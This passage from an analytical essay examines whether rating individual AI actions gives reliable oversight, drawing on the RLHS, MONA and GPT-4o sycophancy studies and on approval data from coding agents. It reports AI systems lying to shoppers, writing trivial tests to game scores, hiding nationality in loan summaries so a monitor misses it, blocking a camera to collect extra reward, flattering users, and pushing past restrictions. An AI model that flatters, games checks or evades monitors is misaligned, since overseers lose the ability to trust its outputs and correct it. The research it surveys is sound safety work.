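They then gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but hid most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result depended partly on the older setup.

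The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in assessing the arguments. Chandna and colleagues also found milder flaws in the programming task, where the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, a limit that might by itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

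They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain with the other reward model for the reading task, or retrain on programming. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the size of the effect and the claim that a standard setup produced it.

The objection seems right, and it makes the original figures a poor guide to how often RLHF produces misleading models. But the bugs are still informative about the proposal for small actions. Without the story, the reward model could reward arguments only for sounding true, and training produced more arguments that did. When the researchers gave the story to both the model and the reward model, the same general approach produced mostly correct answers. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better-informed ratings.

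The evaluators' mistakes were also real, whatever caused the models to write that way. The evaluators had the passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, let alone check an argument against them.

### Flattery and hindsight

People also can't check an answer when the evidence doesn't exist yet. A shopper who asks a chatbot about a television has to rate the advice before the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the shopper's rating then depends on how they expect the purchase to turn out, which the chatbot can influence.

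They define two quantities, which in words are:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the evaluator believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate simulation says about the world

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0, a suitable television 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot says that no television qualifies, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0 in both foresight and hindsight. If it says that television A has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, buying it has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but a hindsight value of −1, because it doesn't have 8K. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the truth when the chatbot is trained on foresight values, but a lower one when it is trained on hindsight values.

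Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. The chatbot could see a table of facts about three options, while the user had to ask about them. For each conversation, the researchers simulated the user's choice and its result. The evaluator compared conversations either straight away or after learning the results. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and the evaluator and ran the simulation, so no people rated conversations for the training itself.

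With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. In one conversation, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot said that no television met the requirement.

They then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, questioned a chatbot trained in one of the two ways, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

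| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Similar people gave the two chatbots almost identical first ratings, although one chatbot was on average worse than buying nothing. First ratings were correlated with real benefit for the chatbot trained on hindsight. The other chatbot had learned to raise first ratings, and its ratings had no significant correlation with benefit, which made them nearly worthless for judging it.

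*Sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear, is a clear example of *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action gets a high rating. The chatbot needed only a false sentence that pleased the customer, not a plan. Uesato and colleagues argue that rating actions individually removes an AI's incentive to change users gradually so that they will be easier to satisfy later. They have a point, because a later change in the user can't raise the rating of an earlier action. But a flattering sentence earns its rating immediately, so rating actions individually doesn't remove the incentive to flatter.

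The habit may also spread to other tasks. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping chatbot on a sycophancy benchmark, where lower scores are better, without further training. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight scored 0.667. These differences are small and wouldn't prove much on their own. Deployed systems, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, provide stronger evidence that flattery can be rewarding.

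Hindsight simulation could help Hugh rate X, the fast command that has a 20% chance of deleting the customer records. If he saw five independent simulations of X before rating it, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one included the deletion. He could then discover the risk without losing the real records.

But the simulation has to include the risk. Liang and colleagues point out that inaccuracies in it don't give the chatbot an incentive to lie, provided that the simulator has no access to what the chatbot said. That is an advantage over asking the chatbot for an explanation. Yet a simulator that has no information about the records will show Hugh five successful clean-ups, and he will approve X more confidently than before. In the shopping task, the simulation only had to show whether a product had a certain feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long processes with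 complicated causes will need more elaborate simulations.

Work on MONA found that approval based on outcomes can also bring back undesired multi-step plans.

### Short steps and checkable steps

The chatbot's false claim, "This television has 8K", is shorter than most solution steps in GSM8K. An annotator with a reference solution could check the arithmetic in those steps, but the customer had no table to check the claim against and could only decide whether to believe the chatbot. If Liang and colleagues had asked customers to rate each sentence separately, the false one would presumably have scored well.

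Longer answers can be safe to rate when the rater has what it needs to check them. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, the reward model rated a complete answer with its argument, and training still made the answers more accurate. In mathematics, smaller units did not always help. When Uesato and colleagues chose the best candidate after every step instead of choosing among whole solutions, the rate of wrong answers rose by one or two percentage points.

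These experiments differ in their models, tasks and raters, so they can't isolate the effect of length. Length also affects what people have time to check. The students in the programming task might have caught more mistakes if each program had consisted of small functions they could test one at a time. Wen and colleagues didn't try this, but suggested studying whether raters who give more detailed feedback would be harder to fool.

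Dividing a program into functions helps only if the evaluator can tell what each one should do and can test it without knowing the rest. After training, the AI's incorrect programs contained fewer functions than before, which made this harder. A designer who wanted small, checkable pieces would have had to require them and make sure that the AI didn't choose the boundaries between them to raise its score.

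## Experiments in which approved steps add up to a bad result

Even if designers fix the size of each piece and make sure a person can check it, an AI might combine approved pieces into a result nobody wanted. Step 4 of the argument for trusting small ratings assumes this won't happen. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that assumption on tasks where the AI received a rating at every step and the damage came from how the steps fitted together.

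They studied *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high total score through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps working together. They expect this to be much harder to catch than a single undesired action, because there are far more possible sequences than single actions and a long plan can lead into situations no person has seen before. Early steps can also make the ratings of later steps unreliable.

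### The same ratings, used differently

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later reward

If an early action makes a large reward possible later, training reinforces the early action too, whether or not anyone understands the connection. An AI trained with MONA instead learns to maximise

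reward now + the overseer's approval now

Approval here is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens. Later rewards don't affect what the AI learns about this action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, as TAMER does. The design is close to Christiano's approval-directed agent.

Suppose Hugh, the overseer, asks an AI to edit a messy file. Tidying the file first adds nothing to the score now but adds 5 later. Disabling the program that checks for errors also adds nothing now but adds 8 later. An AI trained in the ordinary way can discover both tricks by trial and error, and it learns to favour disabling the checker because that adds more. An AI trained with MONA learns to tidy the file if Hugh thinks that tidying will help, and it has no reason to disable the checker unless he approves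 of that too. It can still take steps that only help later, but it relies on Hugh to foresee the benefit.

### What each agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state this difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could get it a better score. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the agent has a control incentive on anything that lies on a path from its action to a reward it is trying to maximise.

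In ordinary training, an action affects the next situation, which affects the one after that, and so on to the end of the task. Each situation also produces a reward, and the agent tries to maximise all of these rewards, so it has an incentive to control every later situation and reward.

Under MONA, the agent maximises only the present reward and the present approval. Its action still affects later situations, but no path leads from those situations to either of them. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, the reward and the approval, but nothing later. The proof consists of checking these paths.

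Under the theorem, the AI still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, so it would gain by making a bad action sound good to Hugh, but it would no longer gain by arranging today for Hugh to give it undeserved approval next week.

### Easy tests

In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was mostly the share of those tests that it passed. The task imitates situations in which people rely on an AI to help define success.

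The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that easy and thorough tests are equally correct, so both earn 0.1, and that the AI's programs pass all the easy tests but only 70% of the thorough ones. In ordinary training, the total is then 1.1 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones. If the rater had noticed the problem and given the easy tests half marks, their total would still have been 1.05.

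Under ordinary training, the AI learned to write easy tests. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it tested its program ten times on the same list, which was already in order. The program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, the AI wrote programs that returned a fixed answer. The AI trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training ten times. Ordinary training led to higher scores on the AI's own tests but worse results on a separate set of good tests, so a developer who looked only at the training scores would have chosen the worse system.

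Two features of the experiment are reasons for caution. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think this affected what it learned in subtle ways. The ratings also didn't reward the MONA agent more for thorough tests than for easy ones, since both earn 0.1 in the example above. MONA removed the benefit of writing easy tests, but the quality of the agent's tests probably depended a lot on the model's existing habits.

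### Loan summaries

In another task, the AI read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The designers didn't want nationality to affect the decision, so they had a separate AI model penalise any summary that mentioned or hinted at it.

The experimenters gave the AI an incentive to use nationality. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" if it didn't, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every one labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. The AI earns 1 for a decision that matches the label and loses 1 for any other, so it can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if it ignores nationality.

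Under ordinary training, the AI scored above that limit and received almost no penalties for its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues then changed the nationality on each application and left everything else alone, including the label. The AI's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. It had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its summaries in a form that the monitoring model didn't detect. The AI trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

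To test whether this was really a two-step plan, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of the model that hadn't gone through the training and let it decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained AI, so the trick needed little cooperation between the steps. Later the trained AI did better, because it had learned to write and read summaries in matching ways.

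In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the AI got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. It still used nationality without mentioning it, much as before. The researchers suspect that Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before this training. If so, the penalty didn't cause the concealment, and the ratings of the summaries did little to guide either agent. The loan task is good evidence that blocking later rewards can prevent a hack, but weak evidence that approval can teach an AI to do a job well.

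### The blocked camera

The researchers also used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The AI earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera points at the hole, and the task ends as soon as the camera records a box going in. But the AI can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Suppose the intended solution takes 10 moves and scores 0.9, while the solution that blocks the camera takes 25 moves and scores 1.75. Moving a box in front of the camera slightly lowers the score and earns no immediate reward, so it is worthwhile only because of the later rewards.

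Farquhar and colleagues calculated each move's approval from a simulated agent that did the task as intended. An AI that planned only one step ahead and otherwise relied on this approval pushed in a single box. The further ahead they let it plan, the more often it blocked the camera. They found the same contrast between MONA and ordinary training when they replaced exact planning with a neural network that learned by trial and error.

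They also started MONA training with an AI that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit. This helps rule out the possibility that MONA only seemed to work because the AI had never come across the trick.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two AI systems bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to split the wins at very low prices. The systems tried several such arrangements but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore doesn't settle on every profitable scheme, though the researchers blame the complicated training setup for this result.

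### Why rating every step wasn't enough

In the test-writing and loan tasks, both agents received identical ratings at every step. Ordinary training still failed because it let later rewards influence what the AI learned about earlier steps. A supervisor who rates each step and then uses ordinary training teaches the AI to follow a process that looks good and leads to a high final score, and some plans that nobody wants meet both conditions.

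The experiments also bear on the dispute between Ngo and Shah about myopic training. Ngo argued that a supervisor who notices a bad plan could just as well punish it during ordinary training. In these tasks the raters didn't notice the plan, and the AI learned it under ordinary training but not under MONA. So myopic training can be safer even when it gives the supervisor no extra insight.

Changing how ratings combine can help in other ways. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up step ratings is a main cause of reward hacking with step-rating models, and that valuing a step by the lowest rating still to come substantially reduces the problem. For example, ratings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than four ratings of 0.6, but a much lower minimum. This helps if at least one step in the bad plan gets a low rating, but it wouldn't help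 with the easy tests, because the rater didn't object to them.

MONA doesn't guarantee that approved steps add up to something good either. If Hugh approves of the code for the open network port and later of the code for the account with a default password, an AI trained with MONA will write both. It has no incentive to aim for the combination, but it can produce it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and consider it much less dangerous than an AI that searches for such combinations. Their comparison seems right for deliberate exploitation, which usually takes several well-chosen steps, but it is less reassuring for ordinary engineering mistakes, which often happen without anyone aiming for them.

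### How accurate the approval has to be

In principle, an AI that plans only one step ahead can do as well as any other. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if each action's approval equals the true value of what would follow under the best possible behaviour. If approval instead equals the value of what would follow with an expert in control, the AI does at least as well as the expert.

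Suppose an expert usually answers complaints with a standard letter, which is worth 5. If someone suggests a phone call, she can tell that calling and then handling the case as usual would be worth 7. An AI that imitates her sends the letter, but an AI trained with MONA makes the call. If the MONA-trained AI improves on her usual choice in many situations, it can become much better than she is.

These proofs require correct forecasts, so the researchers tested the effect of incorrect ones by adding random errors to the approval in the camera task. An AI that planned only one step ahead became less reliable as the errors grew. Planning further ahead could make up for this, and even with large errors there was some planning distance at which the AI did well without blocking the camera.

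Very inaccurate approval could also do harm. An AI that planned one step ahead with no approval avoided the hack better than one with very noisy approval, though an AI without approval had to plan further ahead to do the job.

Random errors are the easiest for the proposal to handle, but Hugh's error about X, the fast clean-up command that may delete the customer records, is the same every time. An AI trained with MONA would therefore run X. MONA removes the influence of later rewards, which makes no difference here because the error doesn't involve a later step.

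### When approval depends on results

Trying an action and seeing what happens could give better forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision for each summary. The score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The copy couldn't learn to cooperate with the AI in training, and the AI still planned only one step ahead.

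The hack came back anyway, and changing an applicant's nationality once again changed the decision, because the AI had learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy. A summary received high approval if it led the copy to a high-scoring decision, although no overseer had looked at it and judged it helpful.

This is a problem for hindsight feedback, which made chatbots more honest in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because the scores for results measured different things. In the shopping task, the score showed whether customers got the product they needed, so the chatbot couldn't raise it by lying about the product. In the loan task, decisions based on nationality raised the score, although the designers didn't want such decisions. Hindsight therefore helps an overseer who can recognise a good result but can't predict it, though it can backfire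 when a result looks good for a reason the overseer would reject.

Each group studied the failure that its own method is designed to prevent. Liang and colleagues tested false claims within a conversation, and didn't give the chatbot a chance to set up a later evaluation in its own favour. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test flattery, and they say MONA can't prevent it. For future systems much more capable than people, they recommend judging actions in advance and using other methods against single-step hacks, such as giving raters better assistance. This relies heavily on assistance, yet people with AI help still often miss the AI's mistakes. An experiment in which the AI could both flatter the rater and prepare a later hack would test the two approaches more fairly.

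### Six ways of building approval

Between a pure forecast and a real result there are several intermediate possibilities. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide how much approval an action gets, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves of the action if it would help them. The AI then gains nothing from starting a plan that the overseer couldn't complete.
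2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues, without seeing what the AI does next. This allows more plans, since people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have thought of. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. The overseer gets the prediction from a better forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
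4. The overseer finishes the task in a realistic simulator, or in reality, and bases the approval on the result. The AI may then gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack without realising it.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result. This is close to ordinary training, except that the AI can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards it collects. This is ordinary training under another name.

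A better forecaster can bring back the hack. In the loan task, people betting on the AI's score might notice that a summary conveyed the applicant's nationality. They would correctly predict a high score but wouldn't have to tell the overseer why. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding what was wrong with it.

Closing the knowledge gap involves a difficult choice. If Hugh relies on his own forecast, he approves of X because he has never heard of the risk to the customer records. A team of database engineers might warn him, and a good simulator might show him the deletion, but both also let in some plans that score well for reasons Hugh doesn't know. It would be safer for the engineers to explain the risk to Hugh and let him decide than to give him a number, because he would then at least approve of the action for reasons he had considered.

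Which of the six works best is still unknown. Farquhar and colleagues tested a few and left the rest to later work.

### How large a step should be

MONA divides hacks into those that need several steps and those that need only one, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a turn of conversation or a single request to a website as natural steps. They advise designers to use the largest step that overseers can still evaluate accurately. A step should also be safely smaller than any action that could do unacceptable damage by itself.

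In the test-writing task, the AI can still cheat within one step. When it writes the program, it can check which test is running and return the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA gives it no reason to avoid this. The researchers argue that single-step hacks like this are often easier to detect, and a reviewer who reads the program would probably spot a list of memorised answers. X is harder to spot and can do far more damage, so a "small" action has to be small in effect as well as short.

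Smaller steps are harder to rate because the overseer has to forecast more of each one's value, and the AI gets all its foresight about later steps from the overseer. A person can tell whether a finished paragraph helps a report, but may have no idea whether the next word does. But if the steps are too large, the AI can hide a hack inside one of them. Nobody has shown that every task has a step size that avoids both problems.

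Designers can also let the AI plan several steps ahead and use approval for whatever comes after that. In a version of the camera task where the AI needed more boxes to block the view, it could plan further ahead without learning to block it. Designers could set a safe limit on planning if they knew how long the shortest hack was, but in practice they would have to guess conservatively.

The danger and the benefit don't always increase steadily as an AI plans further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an AI that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91. The general trade-off between foresight and safety is therefore a rule of thumb, and they don't claim to have proved it.

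### Good moves that nobody would approve

In 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, they understood that it was brilliant. An overseer who rated each move in advance would probably have rejected it, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible for an AI trained with MONA to learn.

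They argue that the loss is sometimes worth accepting, because Go is unusual. Its rules define winning perfectly, so a strange move that reliably wins is a good move. Most real tasks have no perfect definition of success. If an AI earns a high score by a strange method, it may have discovered something valuable or found a flaw in the scoring, and an overseer who doesn't understand the method may not be able to tell which.

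MONA rules out both kinds of strange plan. An AI trained this way can still surpass people by working faster and making slightly better choices than an expert at every step, but it won't learn strategies whose merit the overseer can't see. This limitation would matter little for an AI that approves loans, but a great deal for one that searches for unfamiliar mathematical proofs, which a program can check anyway.

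In 2025 the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they considered too limited to need it. Instead, they advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. But they warned against using a weak monitor as a source of reward in ordinary training, because this can leave an AI with only the bad behaviour that the monitor misses. They suggested using MONA earlier where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

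### Follow-up work

Few later experiments have tested these ideas. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deception by AI agents, and describes related problems, such as an agent that calls a search tool and then guesses the answer without using what it found. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy for reward hacking but leaves multi-turn tasks to future work. It predicts that reward hacking will be worse in those tasks, because an AI can exploit the reward through a series of actions instead of one shortcut.

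*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the blocked-camera experiment. Heath first analysed the DeepMind team's released data. At the end of ordinary training, the AI blocked the camera and collected the extra reward 91.5% of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera to collect extra reward, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm what the original data contain, but they don't come from a new full-scale run.

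Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple model estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run with this method, the AI never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That is hard to interpret as a success for safety, because an AI that seldom pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to push in two. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the approval may have been too weak to teach the AI anything. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might have produced either a competent AI or a new hack. He worked alone, used AI tools to do part of the programming and run some of the experiments, and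 mostly ran each configuration once.

The experiment also gave the learned overseer an advantage that Hugh wouldn't have. To train a model to recognise hacks, someone has to supply examples and label the hacks among them, which is easy when the whole world is a grid of sixteen squares and the designers know about the camera. An overseer who doesn't understand what the AI is doing can't label the examples correctly, and a model trained on his labels would learn to approve the same mistakes.

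## What deployed systems show

In everyday products, people judge an AI's answers and actions on their own work, without a researcher to supply the right answer. This makes products a useful check on laboratory results, but they are a poor way to find causes because developers change several things at once, users choose their own settings, and most published figures come from the company that sells the product. A failure in use can prove that an error happens outside the laboratory, but it seldom shows how common the error is or which step of the argument for trusting ratings of small actions was wrong.

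### Ratings of single replies in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT users' ratings became part of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score each response on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

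An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.55. If they count for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.68, although nobody's opinion of either reply has changed. The other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, so the developers, too, had assumed that combining good parts would produce a good whole.

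Tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so if people like flattery, a flattering model does well in both.

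OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A reply is a fairly small thing to judge, but someone who clicks thumbs-up can only report how it seems at that moment. A man who reads that he is right to be furious with his sister may be delighted with the reply and discover the harm a month later. He may have overrated it because he enjoys agreement (a bias) or because he didn't know the advice was bad (a knowledge gap). OpenAI's accounts don't separate these causes. It is also unclear how much the new signal contributed, since the update combined several changes and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

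OpenAI said it would start giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a kind of hindsight feedback, which should help when people discover they received bad advice, but not when they never find out.

The episode gives some support to Christiano's view that overseers can correct errors as they appear. OpenAI noticed the error within days, partly from users' feedback, and restored an earlier version. But it couldn't take back advice that people had already followed.

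### One command at a time

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on someone's computer, come closer to the proposal, because many of them ask a person to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them.

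If people reject plans more often than commands, that doesn't show they judge commands less well. A plan offers more to disagree with, and a user may reject a safe one because they want something else. A high approval rate for commands doesn't prove carelessness either. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of commands.

The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers most of these rules about as permissive as allowing every command.

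Experienced users are less likely to approve each step individually. New users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to a study by Anthropic summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Over the same range, the share of steps at which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy with experience, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

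*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses logs of real coding sessions, also suggests that people are still paying attention. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, but they pushed back against its response after about 46% of prompts. They object mostly once they can see some of the agent's work.

### Careless approval and uninformed approval

A person can wrongly approve a command because they didn't look at it properly, or because looking wouldn't have told them what it did.

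Anthropic tested the first possibility with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

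Fatigue explains the decline, but not why about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They had less to lose than ordinary users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic checker the default. Still, the result is some evidence against premise 1, that people come close to choosing what is best on simple choices, because the command was short and its danger was visible. Most of the testers could probably have judged it correctly if they had stopped to think about it.

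The other kind of mistake can happen even when users read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 80, users had allowed actions to run without a request. In 31, the request gave the user too little information (a few reports belong to both groups). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. An error rate can't be calculated from these reports because they exclude approvals that did no harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show a one-line raw command, which is less informative than a preview of the changes would be.

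*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case much like X, Hugh's fast clean-up command. An agent issued a database update exactly as its user had requested, but the command would also delete three tables. Claude Code's automatic checker let it through. Another automatic approver was first given a report of what the command did in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. This kind of simulation would have helped Hugh, and it worked here because the sandbox contained the tables.

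Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such information helps people. They asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which would have done something the user had forbidden. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so the request looks harmless by itself.

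Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of screen:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

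The requests were the same size on every screen, so the fall in approvals from 55.0% to 32.5% seems to come from what people knew. The experiment missing from the dog studies would vary both what people know and the size of the action, and this one varied only what they knew. People who had all the facts still approved about a third of the forbidden requests, so knowledge wasn't the only factor.

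Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either of the last two screens. Hossain and colleagues recruited their volunteers through social media and didn't register their analysis in advance. Forbidden requests were also far more common than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert.

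The two kinds of mistake call for conflicting remedies. Anthropic says permission requests can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 200 decisions would take about 54 minutes with the short description. With the full history, they would take more than two hours, and few people would read the last history as carefully as the first.

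### What replaced step-by-step approval

Developers have mostly responded by asking people less often. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI model reviews each action that could do real damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve a bad action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides again.

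*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most commands run inside a sandbox without approval, and a separate AI agent reviews those that would reach outside it. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the commands it reviews, which is another reason not to infer carelessness from a high approval rate.

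These reviewers resemble the learned model that stands in for the overseer in Christiano's design, but their task is easier because they only have to block bad actions, not pick the best one.

Automated reviewers still make mistakes. In tests of an early version, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes without meaning that it could overwrite the record of earlier ones. The reviewer has to infer what a person wants from a few words, a problem that asking the user to approve each action was supposed to avoid. Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review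 when the stakes are high.

Its figures from real use nevertheless favour the automatic reviewer over people as they actually behave. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

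Another approach limits what the agent can do, so people have to judge fewer of its actions. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that agents in its sandbox stop for approval 40% less often than agents outside it. Anthropic also uses sandboxes and virtual machines to restrict what its agents can reach. If Hugh's agent has no access to the customer records, the records are safe whatever he approves. But somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may reach, and an agent that cleans up a database needs access to it.

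### Watching sequences of actions

People and automated monitors that review actions one at a time can miss a plan that spans many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that existing tests hadn't revealed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it.

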